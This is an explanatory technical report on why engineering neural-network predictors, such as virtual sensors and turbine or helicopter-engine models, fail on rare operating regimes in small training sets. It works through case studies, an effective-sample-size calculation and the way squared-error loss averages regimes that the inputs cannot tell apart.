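# Why neural-network predictors fail on rare operating regimes in small training sets

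## Predictors, runs and operating regimes

In engineering, a neural-network predictor is a model that estimates a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a torque or a flow speed, from inputs that engineers can measure or set. Engineers train it on recordings of the real machine. There are often few recordings, because each one requires a test-bench session, a flight or a production batch. Some operating conditions appear in only one or two of them. As a result, a predictor that is accurate in ordinary operation can be badly wrong during an unusual start or a fast load change. Several mechanisms cause this failure, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

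### What predictors are for

One common use is the virtual sensor, a program that estimates something too expensive, slow or awkward to measure directly. *MuViS* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) collects such tasks to compare methods. In one, the model estimates a car tyre's tread temperature from the previous 50 seconds of 11 motion and control signals. In another, it estimates a battery's state of charge, which no instrument measures directly, from quantities such as current, voltage and temperature.

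A predictor can also serve as a fast simulator. In *Development of Reliable NARX Models of Gas Turbine*, Bahlawan, Morini and colleagues modelled the start-up of a 259.5 MW power-station turbine. Their networks predict the turbine outlet temperature, compressor outlet temperature, pressure ratio and shaft speed from the compressor inlet temperature and fuel flow. The models were intended for tuning the control logic and diagnosing faults. To detect faults, an operator compares the prediction with the measurement and treats a persistent gap as a sign of a problem with a sensor or the machine. Rare conditions are a particular problem for this use because a network error looks the same as a fault.

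The turbine networks also take as input the two most recent values of the quantity they predict. During training, these are measured values. In a simulation there are no measurements, so the network uses its own earlier outputs instead. This is called closed-loop prediction, and an early error can affect every later output.

### How engineers train one

A run is one continuous recording, such as one engine start or one flight. Engineers usually cut each run into windows, short slices that each serve as one training example, and pair each window with the measured value the network should output. In the tyre task, a window is 50 rows of 11 signals, with one row per second. If a new window began every second, an hour of driving would give 3,551 windows, each sharing 49 of its 50 rows with the next.

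The network computes its output from the inputs through a large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The default choice is the mean squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the measured value for example $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's output and $n$ is the number of examples. Each example counts equally, so a condition that supplies 1% of the windows supplies 1% of the terms.

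Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in small steps. Each update calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in every weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A stopping rule determines when training ends. Mallick and Choi (2026), in *When Labels Are Scarce*, trained networks to recognise gearbox faults from vibration, using Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. To choose how long to train, they held back one operating condition, checked the networks on it after 50, 100, 200 and 300 updates, and chose 300.

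### Why large files can hold little evidence

A dataset can take up many bytes and still contain few runs and few measurements of the quantities to be predicted. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in bioreactors, the vessels in which drug makers grow cells. An optical instrument produces a large volume of spectra during each run, but runs are slow and expensive, and skilled staff must take samples by hand to measure the quantities a model should predict. The paper therefore defines "small data" as less than the task typically needs, without setting a numerical threshold. The turbine data are small by any definition, with 14 training runs containing 6,435 one-second samples in total.

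Even 6,435 overstates the evidence if the question is how the turbine will behave in its next start. Samples from one start share the same weather, the same state of the machine and the same fuel schedule. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If $n$ observations come in groups of $m$, the effective number of independent observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

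Here $\rho$ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups rather than within them (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). When $\rho$ is 0, every observation counts as independent, and when it is 1, each group counts as a single observation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with $\rho = 0.6$ in which 600 slices of brain recordings, 20 from each independent unit, are worth about 48 independent slices.

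By the same formula, the 200,000 windows in 20 runs of 10,000 are equivalent to about 33 independent examples when $\rho = 0.6$ and about 22 when $\rho = 0.9$. For long runs, the equivalent number of examples approaches the number of runs divided by $\rho$, so sampling ten times faster would barely change either figure, and only adding runs would raise them much.

The formula is only a guide, because it concerns the precision of an estimated average, not the error of a trained network, and engineers rarely know $\rho$. For this reason *Model validation in machine learning* recommends the plain count of independent units as the safer reference when the claim is about new units. The number of independent observations a dataset is worth also depends on what is being estimated. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 clustered rows were worth about 217 independent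 observations for locating the median and about 621 for locating the 95th percentile. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, separate three questions about data from wearable motion sensors: performance on the recordings in hand, on new recordings of the same people, and on new people. In engineering, these would correspond to the same runs, a new run of the same machine, and a new machine. Shi and colleagues measured test evidence, not training, but their figures show how little overlap adds. Cutting the same recordings into heavily overlapping windows gave nearly four times as many windows but less than twice the information.

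Mallick and Choi tested the training side directly by giving their network 12 windows per fault type and varying only how many runs the windows came from. They scored it by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100, penalises both missed faults and false alarms, and weights each fault type equally.

| Runs per fault type | Windows per run | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 44.8 |

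Going from one run to three made a large difference, but going from three to six did not help, perhaps because two half-second windows per run are too few to learn from. A second network showed the same pattern at lower scores. In a separate comparison with six runs per fault type, doubling the windows from each run barely changed the score (51.1 to 50.9), but tripling them raised it to 54.7. The evidence is limited because the table comes from a single random initialisation and the task was to classify faults, not to predict a physical quantity. Each additional run also came from a different combination of speed and load, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding a run from the effect of adding a condition. This matters less for the study of rare conditions, since covering new conditions is a major reason to collect new runs.

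A simulated mechanical system gives a cleaner comparison, though with a kernel method, a form of regression without a neural network. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) kept the total at 400 observations and drew them from 400, 200, 100, 50 or 25 independent trajectories. The error of the more accurate of two estimators rose steadily as the number of trajectories fell. The effect was much harder to see in the less accurate estimator because a larger error from another source hid it.

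Longer runs can also be useful. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, point out that counting each trajectory as one data point is "in general not the correct scaling". They prove that, for a broad class of models, the squared error in the estimated parameters can shrink in proportion to $1/(mT)$, where $m$ is now the number of runs and $T$ the length of each, so both more runs and longer runs can reduce the error. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, had reached a similar result for linear regression, provided there are enough runs relative to the number of inputs.

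The results of Shekhtman and colleagues hold only if the true process belongs to the family of models being considered and the runs contain enough excitation, meaning that the system moves in ways that reveal every parameter. Long runs can therefore be enough for a network to learn a relation that holds in all of them, such as how shaft speed responds to fuel, but it cannot learn an effect that appears only in hot starts if none of the runs includes one. For a rare condition, the useful count is the number of runs in which it occurs.

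### Operating regimes and transients

An operating regime is a set of conditions under which a system's outputs depend on its inputs in roughly the same way. A transient is a period when the system's state is changing, such as a start-up, a shutdown or a fast load change. Transients are harder to predict than steady operation because the output depends on what happened earlier as well as the present inputs.

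A gas turbine starts in four stages. It cannot start by itself, so an electric or diesel motor first turns the shaft with no fuel flowing (dry cranking). The shaft then holds a constant speed while air clears any leftover fuel from the gas path (purging). Next, the control system admits fuel and fires the igniters, and the flame spreads around the burners (light-off). Finally, the fuel flow increases and the shaft speeds up towards idle (acceleration). The link between fuel and speed is different at each stage, and during cranking there is no link because the motor sets the speed.

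Bahlawan and colleagues call a start cold after the turbine has been off for some days, warm after some hours, and hot after a few hours at most. Their training data contain six cold, six warm and two hot starts.

A regime is rare if it appears in few or none of the training runs, regardless of how many windows it fills. The hot start is rare by this definition because its 799 samples, about 12% of the total, come from only two starts. Light-off is brief and would fill few windows, but every successful start includes it, so a set of complete recordings would show it in every run.

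### Three kinds of rarity

A regime may be absent from the data altogether. In the turbine's hot-start training runs, the incoming air was between 20 and 29 °C, while in the cold starts it was as low as about 9 °C. The data therefore include hot starts and cool mornings, but no hot start on a 10 °C morning. The fuel flow in the training runs also never falls below 0.26 kg/s, which leaves out the two unfuelled stages, cranking and purging. More data of the same sort will not add the missing regimes. *Data Augmentation for Imbalanced Regression* (Stocksieker, Pommeret and Charpentier, 2023) explains that an imbalance fades as the sample grows if every region has some chance of appearing, but may persist in a large sample if one region never appears.

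A regime may instead appear in very few runs, as the hot start does. The network then has examples to fit, but two runs are too few to distinguish the general features of hot starts from the peculiarities of those two days. A regime that is absent or scarce in the training set leaves a coverage gap, which is a part of the intended operating range with too few training runs for reliable prediction.

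In the remaining case, the training set contains the rare regime, possibly in many runs, but the inputs do not distinguish it from a common regime. Bahlawan and colleagues' averages for the first second of a start show how this happens.

| Start | Inlet air temperature (K) | Fuel flow (kg/s) | Turbine outlet temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 295.4 | 0.39 | 505 |
| Hot | 295.6 | 0.37 | 565 |

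The two starts have almost identical inputs, but their outputs differ by 60 K, probably because of heat left in the metal from earlier operation. If so, metal temperature is a hidden variable, meaning that it affects the output but is not one of the network's inputs. A network given only air temperature and fuel flow could barely distinguish the two starts, even if it were trained on more hot starts. Bahlawan and colleagues avoided the problem by training separate networks for cold, warm and hot starts, and by supplying recent values of the output. This approach requires the user to know which kind of start is under way.

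A regime can be rare in more than one of these ways. If a single network were trained on all 14 runs with only the two external inputs, hot starts would be both scarce in its training data and nearly indistinguishable from cold starts.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Most research on this subject is called imbalanced regression, and most of it defines "rare" differently from this report. Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, locate the imbalance in the distribution of the target, the quantity to be predicted. They warn that models tend to neglect uncommon target values in favour of common ones. Avelino, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2025), in *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression*, survey methods that begin by giving every target value a relevance between 0 and 1. In the automatic version, the median gets 0 and values far out in either tail get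 1. The user then picks a threshold, and values with a relevance above it count as rare.

A method that looks only at output values suits a forecaster who cares about extreme heat, but it can miss a rare regime entirely. An outlet temperature of 565 K indicates a hot start only when it occurs in the first second. A cold start that begins at 505 K also passes through 565 K on its way to the turbine's rated outlet temperature of 872 K, so the method cannot identify the hot start from that value alone. It can also flag extreme readings from an ordinary regime that may appear in every run.

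Stocksieker and colleagues define imbalance by the inputs instead, and in 2023 they knew of no earlier work devoted to imbalance in continuous inputs. They compare a region's share of the training data with its share of a target distribution, such as the expected conditions of use. Suppose a plant expects 30% of its starts to be hot. Two hot starts in 14 runs is 14%, less than half the intended share. This comparison requires someone to state what the predictor is for, which a ranking of output values does not. It also works only on recorded quantities. If nobody logs the time since shutdown or the metal temperature, this measure can't distinguish the hot starts in the turbine data from the cold ones either.

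## Measured failures in engineering predictors

Few engineers have set out to measure how predictors fail on rare conditions. Most of the published numbers come from studies meant to build an accurate predictor, where the failure appears as a large error in a results table, followed by a sentence or two about the likely cause. The errors were measured, but the experiments can seldom separate one cause from another, so each case below has more than one possible explanation.

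### Hot starts of a gas turbine

The late-2010s turbine study by Bahlawan and colleagues remains useful because it applies the same method to regimes with different numbers of training runs. They trained twelve networks, one for each combination of output and start type, and gave each network a single hidden layer of 12 neurons. For each network, they tried five random initialisations and kept the one with the lowest training error.

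The test set had six cold starts, six warm starts and one hot start. The networks ran in closed loop during these tests, starting from average values from the first two seconds of the training runs. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error, in per cent, for training and then testing.

| Output | Cold (6 training runs) | Warm (6 training runs) | Hot (2 training runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
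| Turbine outlet temperature | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 1.2 | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| Compressor outlet temperature | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Compressor pressure ratio | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.6 → 2.1 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| Shaft speed | 1.3 → 1.6 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 2.6 |

The hot-start networks did worst on pressure ratio and speed, which Bahlawan and colleagues attribute to having only two hot training runs. Predictions of the two temperatures did not get worse. The failure was mild, since even the 3.8% error was acceptable for the study's purposes.

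It also rests on a single hot test run, which had a pressure-ratio error of 3.78%, while errors in the other 12 test runs ranged from 1.07% to 3.05%. If hot starts were no harder than the rest, the hot run would still have the largest error on any given output about one time in 13, and the chance of this happening on at least one of the four outputs is higher. One warm start had a larger speed error than the hot run (2.67% against 2.59%). It also had the largest outlet-temperature error of all 13 runs (2.38%), although its network was trained on six warm starts.

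The training errors suggest that the hot-start network predicted pressure ratio and speed poorly for different reasons. For pressure ratio, its error was 2.5% on its two training runs, higher than the other networks' errors on six. Two runs should be easier to fit than six, so a shortage of runs cannot fully explain the error. For speed, the hot-start network had the lowest training error of the three and the highest test error, as would be expected if it had fitted the peculiarities of its two training starts.

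Bahlawan and colleagues excluded the first ten seconds of every start from the error calculation to allow for the networks' initial delay, so the score omits the 60 K gap between hot and cold starts in the first second. The training loss also gave most weight to the later, nearly steady part of each start. The good temperature results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the opening seconds. Because each start type had its own networks, the experiment cannot show how well a single network would have predicted all three.

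### A constant error on later helicopter flights

A helicopter study found far larger errors, although it had many more runs. *A Supervised Machine-Learning Approach For Turboshaft Engine Dynamic Modeling* (Paniccia, Tucci and colleagues, 2025) used more than 35 hours of data from 196 test flights of a prototype of Leonardo's AW189, an eight-ton twin-engine helicopter. The networks predicted engine torque from five inputs: rotor speed, airspeed, the temperature and pressure of the intake air, and the position of the collective, the lever that changes the pitch of all the rotor blades together.

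Paniccia and colleagues trained on 162 flights, validated on 18 and tested on 16. They compared a feed-forward network with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). The feed-forward network computes the torque at each instant from the inputs at that instant alone. The LSTM carries information forward from one time step to the next, and here it worked on sequences of 20 steps. They divided the mean absolute error in each manoeuvre by the average torque of the flight. On the training data, this relative error was 3.7% for the feed-forward network and 3.2% for the LSTM.

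The errors were close to those figures on nine of the test flights but much larger on six others, reaching 42% in the worst case. On those six flights, the LSTM still followed the torque's rises and falls, but its predictions were too high or too low by a nearly constant amount.

The nine good flights took place in 2016 and the six bad ones in 2018. Paniccia and colleagues consider several explanations. The instruments, their calibration or the engine may have changed between the two campaigns. The networks may also have lacked an essential input, such as the rate of climb, because the torque at a given collective position can differ when the helicopter is climbing. In support of this, they plotted each flight's average collective position against its average torque. Most of the flights with the largest errors lay outside the cluster formed by the training flights, and they conclude that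 the training data did not cover this behaviour.

The plot shows that those flights were different, but not why. One of its axes is torque, so either a recalibrated torque sensor or a new flight condition could move flights out of the cluster. A plot of the inputs alone would have been more informative. If the 2018 flights had combinations of collective position, airspeed and air pressure that were absent from the training flights, the cause would probably be a coverage gap. If their inputs were ordinary and only the torque was different, a hidden variable or a changed instrument would be more likely.

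Next, Paniccia and colleagues moved 11 of the 16 test flights into the training set, taking some from each year, and retrained the networks. The average test error fell from 13.5% to 5.8% for the feed-forward network and from 8.3% to 4.1% for the LSTM. These improvements are hard to interpret because the paper does not specify which flights the later averages cover. If they cover all 16, part of the improvement is a better fit to the 11 flights added to the training set. A fair comparison would score the old and new networks on the five flights that neither had trained on.

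The improvement after retraining also does not settle the cause of the failure. If the instruments were recalibrated before the new campaign, a network can learn the new readings from its flights, provided that something in the inputs, perhaps the weather during that campaign, distinguishes them from the older flights. The retraining is therefore good evidence that flights from the new campaign helped the networks fit that campaign's data, but weaker evidence that they filled a gap in the range of flight conditions.

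### An equation with more information

The same study includes a much simpler model that did well on every test flight, including those from 2018. Paniccia and colleagues used sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), a method that starts from a library of candidate terms and looks for the few that best reproduce the measured rates of change. They applied it to the relation between fuel flow $W$ and torque $T$. The first result was

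$$\dot{T} = -a - bT + cW,$$

where a dot denotes a rate of change and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. Its average error was 13.7%. They then fitted an equation one order higher,

$$\ddot{T} = -b'\,\dot{T} + c'\,\dot{W},$$

and the average error dropped to 1.6%. On each of the 16 test flights it stayed below 3%.

The two-term equation uses fuel flow, an internal engine variable that the neural networks did not receive, so the results do not show that the equation beats a network at the same task. The engine's control system adjusts the fuel to hold the rotor speed steady, so fuel flow already reflects the extra load of a climb, which the collective position alone may not reveal. Paniccia and colleagues warn that a direct comparison may mislead, since the equation describes only one part of the chain from the pilot's controls to the torque.

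The equation had a second advantage, which bears directly on the constant error. Each simulation began from the measured torque, and its measured rate of change, at the start of the manoeuvre. Integrating the second equation once gives

$$\dot{T} = -b'T + c'W + K,$$

where the starting measurements fix the constant $K$ separately for every manoeuvre. If a recalibration added the same amount to every torque reading, $K$ would absorb it and the predictions would be just as accurate as before. The networks had no torque measurement to start from, so nothing could correct an offset of this kind.

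The equation succeeded in 2018, so the same relation between changes in fuel flow and changes in torque held in both years. A large change in how the engine responds to fuel therefore seems a less likely cause. A shifted torque reading and a missing climb rate both remain plausible.

*Helicopter turboshaft modeling via mixtures of experts* (Raffa Ugolini, Tucci and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Leonardo and the Politecnico di Milano, gives an idea of how much measuring fuel flow reduces torque-prediction error. It uses 13 hours of flight data from a twin-engine helicopter. A SINDy equation for torque had an average test error of 1.30% with measured fuel flow and 2.34% with fuel flow estimated from signals available in normal service. The same change raised the error of a mixture of experts, in which a small network blends the outputs of several simple engine models, from 1.79% to 2.69%.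 A black-box model that computed torque directly from recent values of the available inputs had an error of 4.41%.

Measuring the fuel flow reduced the error by about one percentage point in these data. That is far less than the difference between 3% and 42% in the earlier study, which suggests that fuel flow alone does not explain why the equation avoided the 2018 failure. The comparison is loose because the two studies selected flights differently and scaled their errors differently, and Raffa Ugolini and colleagues do not report a shift between campaigns like the one in 2018.

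### Rare failures behind good averages

Raffa Ugolini and colleagues also compared a SINDy equation, a mixture of experts and a black-box model for estimating the fuel flow itself. SINDy had the lowest median error on the test flights, at 1.22%, but its mean error was about $10^8$%, with a standard deviation roughly eight times larger. One or a few runaway simulations among many good ones would produce a mean and standard deviation in that proportion, and the median alone would not reveal them.

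The validation flights did not reveal this failure. SINDy's mean error on them was 1.47%, the lowest of the three methods, so an engineer choosing by validation error would have picked it. The mixture of experts had a slightly higher mean validation error of 2.08%, but it proved much safer in testing, where its mean error was 2.18%. SINDy's equation is a polynomial, which can diverge in a way that many neural networks cannot, so their errors should not be assumed to be as large. The problem with validation applies more generally, because a validation score cannot reflect a failure if the validation set contains none of the conditions that cause it.

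Sadeghi, Miller and colleagues (2026) give a milder example in *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support*, again with a model that is not a neural network. They predicted how the voltage and frequency of a 180 kW electrical generator respond to changes in load, with a band around each prediction designed to contain both measured quantities 90% of the time. They set the band's width from the model's errors in a stretch of recording with 48 load changes, then checked it on a separate run with 96.

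The bands contained the measurements 90.17% of the time over the whole test run, almost exactly as intended. The figure was only 83.12% for load changes in which active power, which does useful work, fell while reactive power, which flows back and forth between generator and load, rose. These events were the least common of the four kinds in the test run and had the narrowest bands. Sadeghi and colleagues think the most likely reason is that too few such events were available for setting the width. Chance may also have contributed, because successive samples within an event are strongly related and a few events can change the percentage considerably.

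### Steady and varying runs in a wind tunnel

In the turbine and helicopter studies, the conditions that caused trouble belonged to particular runs. In *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States found a related effect within single runs. They placed a hollow steel cone in a hypersonic wind tunnel and recorded its vibration with 48 sensors fixed to the inside. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns across neighbouring sensors and moments, estimated the flow speed from 16-millisecond windows of the recordings. In some runs it also estimated the angle of attack, the angle between the cone and the oncoming air.

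Smith and colleagues used 16 runs of 16 seconds each, at five and eight times the speed of sound. The cone pointed straight into the flow in seven of them. Tunnel conditions were constant in four of those seven, and the speed changed continuously in the other three. They kept the middle tenth of every run for testing and trained on most of the rest. Overlapping windows gave roughly 4,000 training examples per run.

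In the constant runs, the mean error was below 2.5 m/s and the 90th percentile was below about 3.5 m/s. In the varying runs, the mean error was between 2 and 6 m/s and the 90th percentile rose to between 4 and 9 m/s. Over all seven runs, the error averaged about 0.25% of the flow speed. These errors are relative to the tunnel's own speed estimate, which may itself be wrong by about 7%.

Smith and colleagues then removed progressively larger blocks from the centre of each run, from 10% to 50% of the run in steps of 10%, and trained the network five times at each size. In the constant runs, losing half the recording caused no systematic rise in error. In the varying runs, the error generally grew with the size of the gap. It rose only slightly in two of them, but much more in the run with the fastest change in speed. In the nine runs at other angles, withholding more data likewise made little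 difference where the angle was constant and raised the error where it varied.

This is the cleanest experiment of the group because the number of runs never changed. In a steady run, the first and last quarters contain nearly all the conditions found in the middle. When speed falls during a run, the middle contains intermediate speeds that the ends do not, so removing it takes away the examples closest to the test data. The variation in conditions within a regime therefore matters, as well as the number of runs that represent it.

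Missing examples explain only part of the difference between steady and varying runs. Training and test errors were similar in each run, so the network was also less accurate on varying conditions that it had trained on. Smith and colleagues say that speed and angle may be harder to estimate while they are changing. Their labels may also add some error, because each is an average over the window, during which the true value changes.

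The errors also differed in form from those in the helicopter flights. While the tunnel speed was changing, the estimates scattered around the reference value with little bias. Taking the median of six successive estimates lowered the 90th-percentile error by about 1.3 m/s on average, but reduced the update rate from 62 to about ten times a second. The same filter would not have helped the helicopter networks, whose errors barely changed from one moment to the next. The angle estimates did have some bias, which the filter did little to remove.

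Smith and colleagues never withheld a complete run from training, so the low errors don't show how well their network would predict speed in a new run. Each run had its own tunnel conditions, and in a steady run the speed hardly changes. A network could therefore give the right speed by recognising the run from some incidental feature of its vibration, without having learned how vibration depends on speed. Such a network would have low errors on the middle of a steady run but could fail on a new run. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their network may rely partly on such run-specific signatures and propose testing it on tunnel conditions left out of training.

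### When two runs were enough

An early NASA study shows that a predictor can succeed with few training runs. Meyer and Maul (1991), in *The Application of Neural Networks to the SSME Startup Transient*, modelled the first six seconds of a Space Shuttle main engine start. They trained on two ground firings and tested on four others. Each network had a single hidden layer of ten neurons and received the preceding 0.4 seconds of several other engine measurements, such as valve positions, flow rates and pressures. The table gives the largest percentage error at any moment, a stricter measure than the averages in the other studies.

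| Predicted quantity | Worst error, two training firings | Worst error, four new firings |
|---|---|---|
| Main combustion chamber pressure | 0.76% | 2.92% |
| Fuel pump discharge pressure | 1.59% | 4.94% |
| Oxidiser turbine discharge temperature | 0.98% | 3.31% |

The networks had not learned everything they needed from the two training firings. Their worst errors were three to four times larger on the new firings than on the training firings, though still below 5%. Meyer and Maul also compared the errors with the normal variation between firings, and found that they were smaller than the width of a band extending two standard deviations on either side of the average start. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that always predicted the average start would also pass the test most of the time. The turbine temperature result is stronger evidence, because that temperature varied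 more between firings than the other two quantities, and on one of the new firings the network's error stayed below 16 degrees Rankine (about 9 K).

All six firings went as planned and took place on the same test stand. Most of the engine's valves follow a fixed schedule during the start, so normal starts are much alike. The hot turbine starts also had two training runs, but these were probably less alike. Hot starts can follow shutdowns of different lengths, so the metal could be at quite different temperatures from one to the next. A regime needs enough training runs to cover its variation, and two can be enough if it repeats closely.

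The two studies differ in their inputs as well as in repetition. The Shuttle networks could use many measurements from inside the engine, some closely tied to the quantity they predicted. The turbine networks had only fuel flow, air temperature and their own earlier predictions. Meyer and Maul also gave two of their three networks an input that marked the change to full automatic control at 3.6 seconds. For the temperature network, this input also marked ignition. These two networks therefore received direct information about the phase of the start. Their study cannot separate the benefit of similar starts from that of better inputs.

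The low errors also exclude the period before ignition. When Meyer and Maul trained the chamber-pressure network on all six seconds, its errors approached 100% before ignition. The pressure is close to zero then, so even a small absolute error is a large percentage. They judged these predictions useless to a safety system and removed the pre-ignition data from both pressure models. Ignition comes about 1.4 seconds after the start command, so nearly a quarter of the six seconds has no pressure prediction.

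Meyer and Maul thought that each of the test site's three stands for this engine might need its own set of networks. They built the models to detect faults, but none of their firings was a faulty start. This is a limited drawback, because the networks only have to predict normal behaviour. An unusual but healthy start would be a harder test, since a large prediction error there could make the safety system shut the engine down.

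## Averaging regimes that the inputs cannot tell apart

A trained network returns the same output for the same inputs, so it cannot be right for two regimes that have the same inputs but different outputs. In the first second of the turbine starts, for example, outlet temperatures differed by 60 K at almost the same air temperature and fuel flow. The training loss determines where the network's prediction falls between the two outputs.

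Suppose that 20 recorded starts have identical inputs, but after 60 seconds the outlet temperature is 500 °C in 18 of them and 420 °C in the other two. The network has to predict the same temperature, $c$, for all 20.

### Why squared error produces the mean

The mean squared error over the 20 starts is

$$L(c)=\frac{18(500-c)^2+2(420-c)^2}{20}.$$

The squared error is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires $18(500-c)=2(c-420)$ and gives $c=492$. At 492 °C, the prediction is wrong by 8 °C on each common start and by 72 °C on each rare one. Each rare start therefore affects the slope nine times as much as each common start, but there are nine times as many common starts, so the two groups' effects cancel.

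Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived the general result for a flexible network with unlimited data. Let $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$ be the conditional mean, the average output among all cases with input $x$. Writing the error $y-f(x)$ as $(y-m(x))+(m(x)-f(x))$ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\mid x\big]=(f(x)-m(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

The cross term vanishes because $y-m(x)$ averages to zero. The first term is smallest when $f(x)=m(x)$. The second term is the spread of outcomes that share the same inputs, and no choice of weights can reduce it.

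When the outcomes come from several regimes, the conditional mean is a weighted sum,

$$m(x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,\mu_r(x),$$

where $P(r\mid x)$ is the probability of regime $r$ given the inputs and $\mu_r(x)$ is the mean output in that regime. In the example, this is $0.9\times500+0.1\times420=492$. If the inputs identify the regime, one probability is 1 and there is no averaging. If they give only a hint, the prediction moves part of the way. Suppose the rare regime were more common on cool mornings and accounted for half of those starts. The prediction for a cool morning would then be 460 °C, a temperature that no start has at 60 seconds.

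Most of the error on rare starts does not show in the overall score. The overall root-mean-square error in the example is 24 °C, a third of the error on a rare start. For two regimes whose outputs differ by $\Delta$, with a rare share $p$, the overall error is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the error on the rare regime is $(1-p)\Delta$. As the regime becomes rarer, the overall error falls while the error on that regime rises. With one rare start in 100, the overall error would be 8 °C and the error on the rare start would be 79 °C.

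Bishop's robot-arm experiment shows how an average of two correct answers can be wrong. The network received a target position for the tip of a two-link arm and output the two joint angles. The arm can reach many positions with its elbow either up or down, but averaging those two elbow angles straightens the arm, so it reaches too far. The root-mean-square positioning error was 0.0578 for an arm with a full reach of 1. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden neurons performed about equally well, so a shortage of neurons was not the cause.

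### Mean and median

Some engineers train with the mean absolute error because it is less sensitive to outliers. In the example, the total absolute error of a prediction $c$ between 420 and 500 °C is $18(500-c)+2(c-420)$, which falls by 16 for every degree $c$ rises. The best prediction is therefore 500 °C, the median.

| Prediction | Error on common starts | Error on rare starts | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
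|---|---|---|---|---|
| 492 °C (mean) | 8 °C | 72 °C | 24.0 °C | 14.4 °C |
| 500 °C (median) | 0 °C | 80 °C | 25.3 °C | 8.0 °C |

The rare starts shift the prediction slightly under squared error, but have no effect under absolute error until they make up half of the data. Neither loss gives a useful prediction for a rare start. The median, which absolute error predicts, is at least a temperature that the turbine reaches, and this may be preferable if a separate check can recognise the rare regime.

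### More runs of the same kind

With 2,000 starts in the same proportions, the best single prediction would still be 492 °C. *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability* (2026) states more generally that, for a fixed set of visible inputs, the best predictor under squared error does not depend on the training set. More data only reduces the scatter of trained networks around that predictor, and in practice some scatter remains because of random initialisation and imperfect optimisation.

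If 10% of all starts are rare and engineers record 20 at random, the average temperature varies from one set of 20 to another with a standard deviation of about 5.4 °C. With 2,000 starts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 °C. The extra starts make the prediction more repeatable but leave it 72 °C wrong on the rare starts.

Training several networks and checking whether they agree does not expose the problem either. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, point out that ensembles trained on squared error still concentrate around the conditional mean. Every member would predict about 492 °C, and a user could mistake their agreement for confidence.

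In closed-loop prediction, the average also becomes part of the next input, so the network continues from a state that no real start passes through. Guilhoto and colleagues observed a related failure in the Lorenz system, a standard simulated example of chaos. With noisy observations, a network trained on squared error produced trajectories that drifted outward from the states the true system visits. A network that learned a distribution of possible next steps reproduced those states with a discrepancy 27 times smaller.

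### Peaks that occur at different times

Regimes can also differ in when something happens. Suppose each of the 20 starts has a temperature spike of 60 °C lasting 5 seconds. The spike begins at 30, 35, 40 or 45 seconds, with five starts at each time, and nothing in the inputs indicates which. At any moment between 30 and 50 seconds, a quarter of the starts are in the spike. The squared-error prediction is therefore a hump 15 °C high and 20 seconds long, which resembles none of the starts. The absolute-error prediction has no spike, because most starts are outside the spike at every moment. An engineer who used either network to check peak temperature against a safety limit would underestimate the peak.

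For smooth peaks there is a simple formula. If each peak is a bell curve with height $h$ and standard deviation $w$, and its timing varies normally with standard deviation $s$, the average curve has height

$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

The peak loses 29% of its height when $s=w$ and 55% when $s=2w$. Statisticians call such differences in timing phase variation. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) describes how it inflates the variance of a set of curves and blurs their structure. For example, the adolescent growth spurt begins several years earlier in some people than in others. *Curve alignment by moments* (2007) shows that the plain average of their growth curves understates the peaks, and that aligning the curves before averaging makes the peaks much more pronounced.

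Timing errors affect brief features most. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the squared error of a wave of amplitude $A$, predicted out of step by an angle $\phi$, as $A^2(1-\cos\phi)$. A flat prediction has an error of $A^2/2$, which is smaller once the shift exceeds 60°, or a sixth of a cycle. For a ripple with a ten-second cycle, a flat prediction therefore has a smaller error than a ripple predicted two seconds out of step, but the same timing error hardly matters for a rise and fall that takes several minutes.

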